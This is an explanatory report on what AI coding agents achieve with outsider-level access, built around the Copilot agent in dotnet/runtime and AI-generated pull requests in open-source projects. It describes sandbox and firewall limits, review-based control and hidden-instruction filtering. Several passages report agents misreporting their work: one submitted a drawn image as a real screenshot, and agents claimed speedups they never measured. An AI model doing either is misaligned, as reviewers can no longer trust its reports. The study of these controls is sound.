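# What useful work AI agents can still do with only an outsider's access

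## What outsider access means and how to measure its cost

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and draft documents, and must decide how much access to their systems to give them. An agent with insider access can read internal records, use shared systems and change both directly, as an employee can. An agent with outsider access receives a task and selected material, works in a separate space, and can only submit a result, which changes nothing until an insider accepts it. Outsider access is appealing because a mistaken or hijacked agent can do much less damage. However, the agent does some work badly or not at all, and trusted people spend hours correcting or completing it.

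Take a bug in a payment system. Suppose a company that processes card payments learns that some customers have paid twice for one purchase.

With insider access, the agent reads the complaints, searches the live system's logs and finds that every double charge followed a slow response from one bank. The company's program had timed out and sent the charge again under a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a second purchase. The agent asks the engineer who wrote that code whether anything depends on the new number. It then changes the program so that a repeated request keeps the old number, runs the tests, releases the fix, checks that the double charges have stopped and refunds the customers.

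With outsider access, an engineer writes a specification that states what the work must achieve, in enough detail for someone outside to do it. She attaches a copy of the relevant code, some made-up transactions, and a few log lines with names and card numbers removed. The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. It simulates a bank that responds slowly, reproduces the double charge, writes a fix and submits it. The engineer reads the change, runs the company's full tests, releases the fix and watches the live system, while someone else works out whom to refund.

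The fix itself might be identical. Most of the difference is that the engineer, rather than the agent, now does the work around it.

### Six rights in one bundle

"Access" in this story covers at least six separate rights. Computer security already divides permissions in a similar way. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, notes that an authorization may cover reading, writing or executing, for one resource or several. A slightly longer list is useful for an agent's work.

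| Right | Insider agent | Outsider agent | A looser setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | The whole codebase | A copy of the relevant part | A copy of everything |
| Reading private data | Complaints and live logs | Made-up transactions, cleaned log lines | Real records without names or card numbers |
| Running code | On the company's machines | In a bare sandbox | In a sandbox with the company's full tests |
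| Reaching the network | Open | None | A short list of approved sites |
| Changing shared systems | Releases the fix, sends refunds | Submits a proposal | Releases low-risk changes alone |
| Talking to colleagues | Asks anyone | Reads the specification | Sends questions to one contact |

An organisation can loosen any row and leave the others alone. The payments company Stripe has done roughly that with its in-house coding agents, described in its two-part article *Minions* (February 2026). The stakes resemble those of the invented bug, since Stripe's code moves well over $1 trillion in payments a year. An engineer usually starts an agent from a message in the company chat, and the agent can read the whole thread, internal documentation, tickets and the source code. It runs tests on an isolated development machine. Stripe reports that the agent cannot reach real user data, live services or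 arbitrary internet addresses from there, and that its work ends in a proposed change that a human reviews. In February, more than 1,300 such changes a week went into Stripe's code, none containing any human-written code. In May, *Stripe Minions* (Gray, 2026) put the figure at thousands a week. These agents have an insider's access to information, and much of Stripe's code depends on homegrown libraries that no model would know from elsewhere. Their output is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do with only a brief and a few files, even though their ability to act is as limited as an outsider's.

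OpenAI divided the bundle of access differently. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team there that built a software product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. Each task gets its own isolated copy of the application, with logs and performance measurements, which the system deletes afterwards. An agent can therefore check that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds without touching the one people are using. But the agents often merge their own changes, and human review is optional. The team also found that knowledge in chat threads, shared documents or people's heads was useless to an agent that could not reach it, and kept moving it into the files the agent works on. This took insiders' effort, but they could write a rule down once and use it for every later task.

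Human employees rarely have every right in the table either, and often have far fewer. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, a copy of one clause of the card industry's security standard, bars live card numbers from test environments unless those environments have the full protection required for card data. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4* separates testing roles from production roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The engineer with the double-charge bug would have worked under both limits. A fair estimate of what an agent loses by having only outsider access therefore compares its access with what an employee in the same job actually has.

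### Automatic limits and human sign-off

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) distinguishes security against outsiders from security against insiders. Security against outsiders relies on fixed, automatic limits. Whatever a user types into a new Facebook post, the software should never show them a stranger's private messages, and no employee should have to check the post to ensure this. There are too many users for any other method, and they need only a few narrow permissions. Engineers need broad and detailed access to do their jobs, so security against insiders relies on people checking each other's work. For example, a second engineer approves a sensitive command or reviews code before it can touch user data. Shlegeris treats the two as ends of a spectrum and expects AIs working as engineers to need insider access.

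Outsider access for agents combines a fixed limit, the sandbox, with a decision about whether to accept each result. The sandbox takes about the same effort to maintain whether ten agents work in it or ten thousand. A person often makes the decision to accept a result, and the hours this takes grow with every submission. Most of the ongoing effort the restriction requires therefore goes into reviewing results before they are accepted.

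### Three older ways to use work from strangers

Software projects use pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when a maintainer (someone with the right to merge changes) merges them. GitHub's *About forks* explains that a contributor without permission to change a project can work on a separate copy, called a fork, and propose the changes back. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the remaining stages as automated checks, line-by-line discussion, revision and the merge. InnerSource Commons' *Risks and Guardrails*, guidance on using open-source practices inside companies, already recommends treating AI agents like any external contributor, with insiders reviewing, validating and integrating what they send.

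Contracting applies the idea to almost any kind of work. Under the general rule of the US tax authority, the IRS (2017), someone is an independent contractor if the payer controls only the result of the work, not how it is done. A freelancer who receives a brief and sends back a file fits the outsider pattern closely, but a contractor with a company laptop does not. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, counts anyone with authorized access to an organisation's resources as an insider, whoever employs them, including vendors and repair staff with a badge.

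The strictest arrangement is the air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. Shirey gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk between them. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also uses "air gap" in its entry for *logical perimeter*, where it means the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews what leaves a system. Both meanings apply to air-gapped review, in which people carry everything across by hand and inspect it on the way. This review is slow and gives an outsider no live channel into the system.

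### The cost of one task

For a single task at a given level of access, the balance is:

Net value = p·v − w·(s + r + h) − L

Here p is the chance that insiders accept the result, and v is what an accepted result is worth. The bracket holds insider time, the hours that trusted people spend on an agent's work: s hours to specify the task and prepare the material, r hours to review the result, and h hours to run it, relay information or repair it. Each hour costs w. L is the expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. It includes harm from a bad fix that passes review and, for an insider agent, from anything the agent might break or leak directly.

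Rejected work still uses up insiders' hours. The formula counts delay as a reduction in v, since a fix for double charges is worth less next week than today. It leaves out the agent's running costs, on the assumption that they are similar under both kinds of access. p measures success at the acceptance check, which is whatever decides that submitted work is good enough, such as a reviewer, a test suite, a client or a proof checker. For pull requests, the usual proxy for p is the merge rate, the number merged divided by the number no longer open. If a merged change turns out to be wrong, the damage counts toward L.

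The cost of the restriction is the net value with insider access minus the net value with outsider access. It equals the value lost, plus the price of the extra insider hours, minus the harm avoided. If the harm avoided exceeds the other two combined, the restriction is a net benefit.

That calculation assumes the company can always buy another hour of insider time at price w. Often it cannot, because few people know the system well enough. If insiders have H hours in total and there are more tasks than they can handle, the number of accepted results is p·H/(s + r + h).

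The figures below are invented. They give each fix a value of $3,000 and each insider hour a cost of $100.

| | Insider access | Outsider access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, p | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specifying, s | 0.25 hours | 1 hour |
| Reviewing, r | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours |
| Running and repairing, h | 0.25 hours | 0.75 hours |
| Expected harm, L | $150 | $30 |
| Net value per task | $2,450 | $2,120 |
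| Accepted fixes from 40 insider hours | 36 | 12.8 |

The restriction costs $330 per task, or about 13%: $300 in lost value and $150 in extra hours, less $120 of harm avoided. Output measured in accepted fixes falls by 64%. The two results differ because the first values an hour at the engineer's wage, but when other tasks are waiting, an hour spent on one fix is unavailable for another. Whether the restriction is worthwhile also depends on how an hour is valued. At the engineer's wage, outsider access is the better choice once the expected harm from an insider agent exceeds $480 per task, for instance a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $480,000 accident. With only 40 hours and a long queue, the expected harm would have to exceed $1,752 per task.

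Companies that use agents heavily describe the second situation. Stripe calls developer attention one of its most constrained resources, and Lopopolo's team treated human time as the fixed constraint and designed everything else around it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same pressure. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while slow feedback and scarce expertise push up the cost of verifying the result. The paper predicts that firms will respond by using unverified work, which in the terms above means cutting r and letting L grow.

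How much review is worthwhile depends on how often the work is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) splits the time that an AI-assisted task takes into specifying, waiting, checking and repair, and counts the later cost of missed errors separately. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it missed no errors. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment used a single AI model with the price of checking written into its instructions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. It still shows how a review can look efficient when only time is measured, while missed errors add to the later cost.

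Review time also limits how much time a better model can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from real work in 44 occupations, modelled an expert who reviews an AI model's draft and does the job personally if the draft fails. An unaided expert took 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109, estimated from the time graders spent. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and won the comparison with the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the speedup is 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), or 1.12 times. If no draft ever needed redoing, it would still be only 404 / (4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times. A far better model would barely raise that limit unless reviews also got faster.

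Even this calculation makes outsider access look better than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task into the prompt, so the calculation leaves out the time someone would spend specifying the task. They also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people, and these exclusions closely match the rights an outsider lacks.

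### Impossible, worse, or slower for the insiders

Some tasks become impossible, and p drops to zero. The outsider agent cannot refund anybody, because it has no customer records and cannot move money. Similarly, the PCI Security Standards Council, which runs the card industry's standard, says an assessor cannot certify a system from its test environment, because until the system is in operation, nobody can confirm that its audit logs capture what they should.

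A task that is impossible with only an outsider's access can become possible with help from someone who has more access. If an engineer searches the payment records for the agent and passes back an anonymous list, the agent can work out the refunds, but h increases. Such help would not work in the case that the PCI Security Standards Council describes, because the evidence does not exist until the system is live.

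An agent can still do other tasks with an outsider's access, but it does them worse, which lowers p or v or raises L. Suppose a second bank also answers slowly but reports the delay with a different error code. An agent with the live logs would see both patterns, but one with only a few log lines from the first bank would fix half the problem and still pass every test it has. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly found that models performed worse when their prompts gave less context.

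In the remaining cases, the result is just as good but takes more of the insiders' time, so only s, r and h change. The engineer who spends an hour cleaning log lines and writing a specification gets the same fix that an insider agent would have produced from the complaint alone.

Ordinary records capture some of these losses better than others. A merge rate reflects worse work only when reviewers notice it. It excludes impossible tasks, since nobody submits them, so an organisation that sends its agents only suitable jobs can report a high merge rate even if they can't do most of its work. The extra hours are also easy to miss, because few teams log the time an engineer spends preparing a task for someone else.

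## GitHub's Copilot agent in the .NET runtime project

The team at Microsoft that develops .NET, a platform for building and running software, has published an unusually detailed record of an agent working with roughly an outsider's permissions. The team's dotnet/runtime project contains the core code that every .NET program depends on, more than 14 million lines that have to work on Windows, Linux, macOS, phones and the web. In May 2025 the team began assigning tasks there to the Copilot coding agent, which GitHub launched that month and now calls Copilot cloud agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer on the team, describes the results in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026). The agent opened 878 pull requests, and maintainers merged 535 of them. Toub's counts of comments, corrections and days give a rough measure of the time insiders spent, though he doesn't count reviewers'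 hours.

### From assignment to merge

A task starts when someone with write access (the right to change the project directly) assigns the agent an issue (a bug report or feature request) or mentions the agent in a comment. The agent ignores comments from anyone else, but strangers can still write the issues it reads. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents says that GitHub filters out hidden characters because they could carry instructions that the person assigning the task would never see.

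GitHub then creates a temporary computing environment and destroys it when the session ends. The agent can use it to read the project's files, edit a copy, build the program and run tests. The agent cannot reach other projects, and it receives no passwords or access keys except those that administrators set aside for it. A firewall blocks internet addresses that are not on an approved list. When the agent tries a blocked address, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers programs that the agent starts from its command line, but not the setup steps that run beforehand or the outside tools that administrators connect. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack could get around it.

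The agent can save its changes to only one branch, a parallel version of the project's files. This is normally a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and never the main version. The agent then opens a draft pull request from that branch. GitHub's mid-2025 guide *Using Copilot coding agent effectively in your organization* describes the agent as "treated as an outside collaborator". It cannot mark its draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it. If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so somebody else has to approve the change.

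A separate restriction applies to the project's own tests. Large projects use workflows, automated jobs that build and test each proposed change, often on many kinds of machine. Some workflows hold secret keys that a malicious change could leak, so by default workflows do not run on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button to allow it. The agent can run tests in its own sandbox before then, but the workflows may cover machines and settings that the sandbox lacks.

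In March 2026, GitHub gave project administrators a setting that skips this approval, but kept the approval as the default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* says that waiting for a person "slows down the feedback loop". Without the setting, an agent that corrects a failing test has to wait for another click before learning whether the correction worked. The approval mainly protects the project's keys, so a project whose workflows hold no keys loses little protection by skipping it.

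Administrators can loosen other limits separately. Until November 2025, the agent could not work in a project that had a rule it could not follow, such as a requirement to sign each change cryptographically. GitHub then let administrators exempt the agent from chosen rules (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*), and the agent has since become able to sign its changes. In April 2026, GitHub also let administrators set one list of approved addresses for all of an organisation's projects (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). None of these settings allows the agent to merge anything.

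An outside human contributor normally works in a separate fork, whereas the agent's branch sits inside the project itself. This difference limited how much the agent could help the .NET team. When Toub wrote, it could not edit pull requests that came from forks, and nearly all human pull requests in dotnet/runtime came from forks. Maintainers often make small corrections to other people's pull requests, and Toub expects they would use the agent much more if it could make these corrections for them.

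### Ten months of pull requests

The record runs from 19 May 2025 to 22 March 2026.

| Who wrote the change | Opened | Merged | Closed without merging | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 87.1% |
| Community members | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 79.7% |
| Copilot agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 67.9% |

These groups did different work. Toub notes that people tend to take the complex tasks that need judgement, while the agent gets narrower ones, which should favour the agent. But the team sometimes used the agent to try out an idea that no engineer would have spent a day on, and closed the pull request once it had an answer. In one case the agent wrote several hundred lines for a new text-search method, and measurements showed the method was not worth adding. The table counts that as a failure, although it saved hours of an engineer's time.

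The table also cannot show how much insider access would have helped. Microsoft's staff submit their changes as pull requests too, usually from forks. They know the project and their colleagues better than most community members do, which may explain part of the seven-point gap between the two groups, but the groups also choose different tasks.

Maintainers reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 from all other contributors, including automated update programs (0.8%). Three reverts are too few to make the difference meaningful. Toub found reverts by searching titles for the word "revert", so the count also leaves out faults that someone fixed later without reverting the change. The result gives no sign that the agent's merged work was worse than other contributors', but it is a weak test.

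Results varied much more by type of task.

| Type of task | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
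| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Cleanup needs little knowledge beyond the code itself. Toub asked the agent to remove conditions that had become always true, and it changed 112 files, working out the right edit for each. It missed part of the project until he told it to search everywhere. A clear bug report can also be enough when the fault is hard to find. The agent traced an obscure fault in .NET's text-pattern matching to a single line, in code Toub did not know well. He reviewed the fix in five minutes and thought finding the fault himself might have taken a day.

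The size of a change mattered less than how clearly the task was defined. Maintainers merged 80% of changes of one to ten lines and 64% of those between 101 and 500 lines, but 72% of those over 1,000 lines. Toub thinks the rate was higher for the largest changes because they were mostly mechanical and carefully specified.

Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added in merged pull requests. One risk is that an agent writes a test that passes only while an existing bug remains. If someone later fixes the bug, the test fails and the fix looks like a mistake. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the behaviour a test checks for is correct, as well as whether the test passes.

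### The first weeks, when the agent could not build the project

The team turned the agent on as soon as GitHub released it, without preparing the project. Engineers did not know about the firewall, which blocked the packages (ready-made components) that .NET needs to build. No one had written down how to build the project either, which has dozens of options and can take more than 20 minutes even on a fast machine. The agent therefore submitted code that it had never compiled or tested.

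This happened in public, and commenters on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News compared the agent to an incompetent contractor. One pull request, for a feature on iPhones, drew more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile, as the agent struggled to get the build working. The team eventually locked the discussion. Toub replied that any new developer would have struggled without being able to build or test the code or download tools.

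In May the team opened the firewall to the package sources and wrote the agent an instruction file on how to build the project. The team also added setup steps that built everything before the agent started, because the agent's own builds kept running out of time. The merge rate was 38.1% for pull requests opened before the first of these changes and 69% for those opened after.

Toub gives only the percentages, but the agent opened just 24 pull requests in May, and the only counts that fit his totals are 8 merged out of 21 before and 527 out of 767 after. The first sample is small, but at a 69% rate, about 14 of the 21 would be expected to merge. Eight is roughly three standard deviations below that, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

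The improvement cannot all be credited to opening the firewall, because the team also changed the instructions and the setup steps in the same month. Instructions could tell the agent which build command to use, but it still needed the firewall opened to download blocked packages. Isolating the value of running tests requires a controlled experiment, and researchers have since run one that forbids agents from running them.

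The monthly merge rate was between 59% and 70% from June to October and between 69% and 72% from November to March. The team also kept adding to the agent's instructions during that time. Under one new rule, the agent was not to test the exact wording of error messages, since .NET translates some of them and the test would fail on a computer set to Japanese. Another discouraged it from making a component's private code accessible just to test it, because other code might come to depend on it. An experienced colleague would know both rules, but the agent couldn't learn them from the task itself.

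Engineers also got better at choosing tasks, and results from a related Microsoft team show how much that can matter. In *How the .NET MAUI Team uses GitHub Copilot for Productivity* (2025), the agent's merge rate over four weeks was 82.4% in a project where engineers gave it simple refactoring, and 16.7% in one where they knowingly gave it tasks that might be too hard. Those rates cover only 17 and 54 pull requests, and count any that were still open as unmerged. Other contributors also had a lower merge rate in the second project, at 52.9% against 87.8%, but that difference was 35 points, compared with 66 for the agent.

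The models also improved. Toub was using Claude Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5 in October 2025, and GitHub later let users choose among newer models, which he says produced noticeably better work. He still concludes that preparation mattered more than the model. That is plausible for the first jump, because the rate had already reached 69.2% in June, though on only 13 pull requests. His data are not enough to determine what caused the later, smaller rise.

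A project that adopts the agent today would avoid part of this trouble, because GitHub's default list of approved addresses now includes the main package sources for C#, in which much of .NET is written, and for many other languages. Allowing these sources weakens security much less than letting the agent reach any address, and downloading a public package gives the agent no power to change the project.

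Missing access can also lead an agent to submit false evidence. An engineer on the MAUI team asked the agent for a screenshot of an Android app it had written. A configuration problem kept the agent from starting the simulated phone, so it wrote a program that drew a phone showing what the app might look like, and submitted the drawing as the screenshot. The team now recommends telling the agent to give up and report the error when it can't complete a step. Without that instruction, a reviewer may have to check whether the agent did what it reported, as well as whether the code is right.

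### The time that reviewers spend

The agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 review comments, compared with 7 for those from people. More than 20 comments appeared on 24.5% of the agent's merged requests and 15.5% of the human ones. Most comments were specific suggestions about the code. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 classified only 1.8% of the human comments on merged requests as questioning the overall approach.

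People also repaired the agent's work. Humans added commits (saved sets of changes) to 52.3% of its merged pull requests, while 10.3% of merged human pull requests had commits from someone other than the author. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the extra work, because an employee's corrections count as outside help if she asked the agent to write the pull request but not if she wrote it herself. Toub says engineers often stepped in because making a fix was faster than explaining it.

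Of the agent's merged pull requests, 29.9% needed no further commits after a person first commented, 33.5% needed one to three, and 8.3% needed more than ten. The agent made 1,332 of the commits after those first comments, and humans made the other 838 (39%).

Vague or incomplete requests added to this work, because the agent usually did only what a request spelled out. One engineer asked it to bring test coverage, the share of code that the tests exercise, as close to 100% as possible. Its first attempt reached 71.8%. After four more requests, one of which set a target of 90%, coverage was 75.1%. In another case, the agent correctly fixed the exact fault a colleague had reported, but the colleague later found variations of it and had to write a second fix. A longer specification might have avoided either problem, but someone would have had to spend time writing it and, in the second case,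 know about the variations.

Review time is hardest to find when one person can create work for many others. On a flight in January 2026, Toub used only his phone to start nine pull requests, ranging from a small bug fix to the 112-file cleanup. He estimates that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, or five to nine hours in total for the team. A week later, three were still open, partly because reviewers had not reached them despite his repeated reminders. Seven were eventually merged. That is 0.8 to 1.4 merged changes per hour of review, not counting the time he spent describing the tasks. He estimates that the cleanup alone would have taken him a couple of hours on a laptop.

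Lack of review also explains many of the agent's apparent failures. Of the 253 pull requests that closed without merging, Claude Opus 4.6 classified 112 as drafts that expired after 30 days without activity. Toub describes these as work that nobody reviewed in time. The model classified only 41 as taking a wrong approach, about 5% of all the agent's merged or closed pull requests. Leaving out the 112 would raise the agent's merge rate from 67.9% to 79%. That figure is probably too generous, since reviewers may have ignored the least promising drafts, and some contained no code. Leaving out expired drafts might raise the human merge rates too.

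A few people did much of the reviewing. Toub and one other maintainer wrote 36% of all human comments on the agent's pull requests, and the ten most active reviewers wrote 61%. If any of them stopped reviewing, the team would merge fewer of the agent's changes. But the number of people reviewing the agent's work grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

Toub still considers the exchange worthwhile. Counting those he assigned to the agent, he opened an average of 16 pull requests a month in dotnet/runtime from May to September and 35 a month from October to March. The agent wrote 77% of the later ones. The number of pull requests is a poor measure of their value, and some of this work had a low priority. Among the agent's pull requests that linked to an issue, a fifth addressed one more than two years old. Maintainers had agreed that these problems needed fixing but had never found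 the time.

The same agent took less of reviewers' time in a smaller project. Toub compares dotnet/runtime with a C# toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The toolkit began in spring 2025 and has about 106,000 lines of code.

| | dotnet/runtime | C# toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 67.9% | 77.3% |
| Share of all the agent's pull requests with human commits | 45.1% | 32.6% |
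| Median time a pull request took | 50 hours | 17.4 hours |
| Review comments per 100 changed lines | 3.73 | 0.37 |

Much of the toolkit implements a published specification, so the agent had to guess at less unwritten history. A new codebase is not enough by itself to produce a high merge rate. Microsoft's Aspire project dates only from 2023, yet the agent's merge rate there was 64.8%, the lowest of the seven .NET projects Toub compares.

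### Windows machines and a benchmarking bot

The agent's sandbox ran only Linux, on the x64 processors found in most servers. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists this as a requirement of the service. The agent could write code for Windows but not compile or test it. A maintainer had to wait for the project's own tests to fail and then pass the error back to the agent. The same problem affected code for Apple devices, for phones, and for processors that use the ARM design instead of x64.

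In one attempt, Toub asked the agent to make a .NET function use an encryption component built into Windows. The agent first mixed together the code for different systems, and needed several rounds of feedback to separate it. It could never test the Windows part. After more than 20 commits and a closer look at how much the change increased the size of finished programs, the team closed the request. The task was difficult partly because the agent had no Windows machine, and partly because the work required judgement about how the change would affect the rest of .NET.

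Engineers learned to keep most such tasks away from the agent and use AI tools on their own computers instead, so the merge rate leaves out many tasks that the agent could not do well. GitHub improved its support for other platforms shortly before Toub wrote, but the remaining restrictions still kept the .NET team from using that support. The restriction to Linux came from the particular sandbox and is not a requirement of outsider access, since a Windows sandbox would let the agent test Windows code without any power to merge it.

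Performance work had a similar problem, because showing that a change makes a program faster takes reliable measurements on suitable machines. The agent could write complicated optimisations when a person told it exactly what to do, but it also claimed speedups it had never measured, such as a doubling of speed. The team requires evidence for every performance change, whoever wrote it.

The team solved part of this problem with EgorBot, a program that already ran speed tests for the project on dedicated machines with several types of processor. The team wrote instructions for the agent on how to use it. The agent writes a speed test and requests a run in a comment on its pull request. EgorBot runs the test and posts the results in another comment, which also triggers the agent to analyse them.

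In one case the agent fixed a slow text search, and the bot's tests on Linux and Mac machines confirmed a significant improvement. In another, the results were disappointing. When a maintainer asked why, the agent found a flaw in its approach and tried a better one. The team eventually closed that pull request, but needed little human effort to find out that the first idea did not work.

Through the bot, the agent gets measurements from machines it cannot log into, so no engineer has to run the test and copy back the result. This reduces h in the cost formula, the hours people spend running tests and relaying results, and may raise p because reviewers get the evidence they need. Somebody still has to build the service and isolate its machines, since it runs code that an agent wrote. By March 2026 the team had eight such sets of instructions, including ones for analysing failed tests and sorting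 new issues. Toub describes the approach as early and does not give a separate merge rate for performance work since the bot became available.

### Tasks chosen by insiders

The agent had an outsider's permissions, but a maintainer requested each of the 878 pull requests. This means an insider had already judged each task worth trying, unlike with the unsolicited AI contributions that strangers send to open-source projects.

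Toub describes doing this on his phone one Saturday in October 2025. In about an hour he read through old issues and assigned more than 20 to the agent. For each, he considered whether the problem was clear, the fix was within the agent's abilities and the scope was manageable. Sometimes he also told the agent what he thought was wrong and roughly how to fix it, as he did for a fault that appeared when several parts of a program used the same data at once. The agent confirmed his diagnosis, wrote the fix and added a test, and he reviewed the result in ten minutes.

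Each choice took only a few minutes but drew on years of experience with the project. Some of the reviews also drew on that experience. One issue from that day proposed that .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent made the change competently, but when Toub reviewed it, he saw that the agent had also had to alter existing tests that recorded a deliberate decision to accept the patterns. He closed both the pull request and the issue. A reviewer who checked only whether the code did what the issue described would probably have merged the change.

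Knowledge of the project seems to have mattered more than skill with this particular agent. The ten people who used the agent most had a merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60. All of them could choose tasks and judge results as insiders, so the comparison does not show how the agent would do if someone who didn't know the project assigned its work.

In October 2026, the tracker Amplifying reported that people had merged 78,769 of 115,560 pull requests (68.2%) by the Copilot agent across public GitHub over eight weeks. That is almost the same as the .NET rate, but the two are hard to compare because public GitHub includes everything from major infrastructure to hobby projects, and their owners apply very different standards. The figures also don't measure how much time people spent on review.

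Some of that work may no longer begin with a person choosing a task. GitHub now lets users run the agent on a schedule or in response to project events, such as a new issue. This saves the minutes maintainers would spend choosing tasks, but when a task is unsuitable, a reviewer has to read and reject finished code, which takes longer than reading and rejecting the original issue.

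## Unsolicited AI pull requests in open-source projects

Open-source projects have long accepted pull requests from strangers. Many strangers now have an agent look for a problem, write a change and submit it, sometimes without reading the change themselves. These agents are outsiders in every respect. Even their tasks are chosen outside the project, so maintainers cannot turn a task down until the code has arrived.

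### Apache DataFusion's queue

Apache DataFusion is a query engine that other programs use to search and analyse large tables of data. It had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) by Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some of the accounts Lamb looked at had submitted more than 500. He thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review before submission.

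Lamb's main complaint is that much of the code is correct but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. He adds that people make all three mistakes too. For example, several authors sent patches to the part of DataFusion that plans subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for some new query and led to bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped taking the patches and are now working on a general design.

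Before agents, a stranger had to learn DataFusion, the programming language Rust and the project's procedures to submit anything. Lamb took that effort as a sign of commitment and gave every author a review in return. An agent removes most of the author's effort, but reviewing takes as much as before. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he says his comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. He could have given those comments to an agent himself.

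The project responded with several new rules. Contributors without write access may now have only three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. Under its AI policy, agents should submit pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Maintainers also use a script to find prolific contributors who probably put little effort into each request. They close these contributors' requests if the contributors ignore review comments or paste in an agent's answers.

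DataFusion also changed where its automated tests run. They used to run on computing capacity supplied by the Apache Software Foundation, the project's parent organisation, and on some days in the autumn a test job waited more than seven hours to start. The tests now run in each contributor's own fork, on their GitHub allowance, and the project's own tests start within minutes again. This is the clearest success Lamb reports. It worked because a project can require strangers to supply their own computing time, but it can't get a maintainer's judgement from them, and the number of open requests was still climbing on 1 December. A cap on each account's open requests also does little when the number of accounts is growing, since a hundred newcomers could still have 300 requests open between them.

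Lamb now asks for changes much more often, and some of the results are good. One pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after he repeatedly asked the contributor to read the agent's comments and explain them in their own words. Another went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the final version made the change in behaviour easy to see. Each improvement took several rounds of expert review. Other maintainers seem to save that time by approving requests because a coding agent approved them, which Lamb says is hurting code quality.

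Handling strangers' pull requests also leaves less time for other work. By October, Lamb was often taking weeks to get back to regular contributors, and two large efforts to make queries faster were moving more slowly than he wanted. He now prioritizes pull requests that others have already approved and those from users of the software, past contributors, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He admits this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record.

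### How common the problem is

Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. "Slop" usually means low-quality AI output produced in bulk. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, and those running projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at nearly a third. These figures are impressions, and they count good code as well as bad if an AI wrote it. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main worry, while those of smaller projects named code quality. About a third of projects formally allow AI-assisted contributions, a tenth ban them, and the rest have no finished policy.

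Three in four maintainers in the survey use AI to help vet incoming contributions, and people who use AI say it cuts review time by more than 40%. A 40% cut would let the same people review about 1.7 times as many pull requests, which would not be enough to keep up with three times as many.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests titled or labelled as slop, AI spam or something similar. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed above 320 through July. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of the total.

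Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests they had labelled as slop, or 0.6%, and half of the rejected ones closed within about six hours. The method almost guarantees a low merge rate, since maintainers rarely merge something they have labelled as slop, so the rate does not show how often strangers' AI code is any good. The total is a lower bound on the amount of slop, because many projects close such requests without labelling them.

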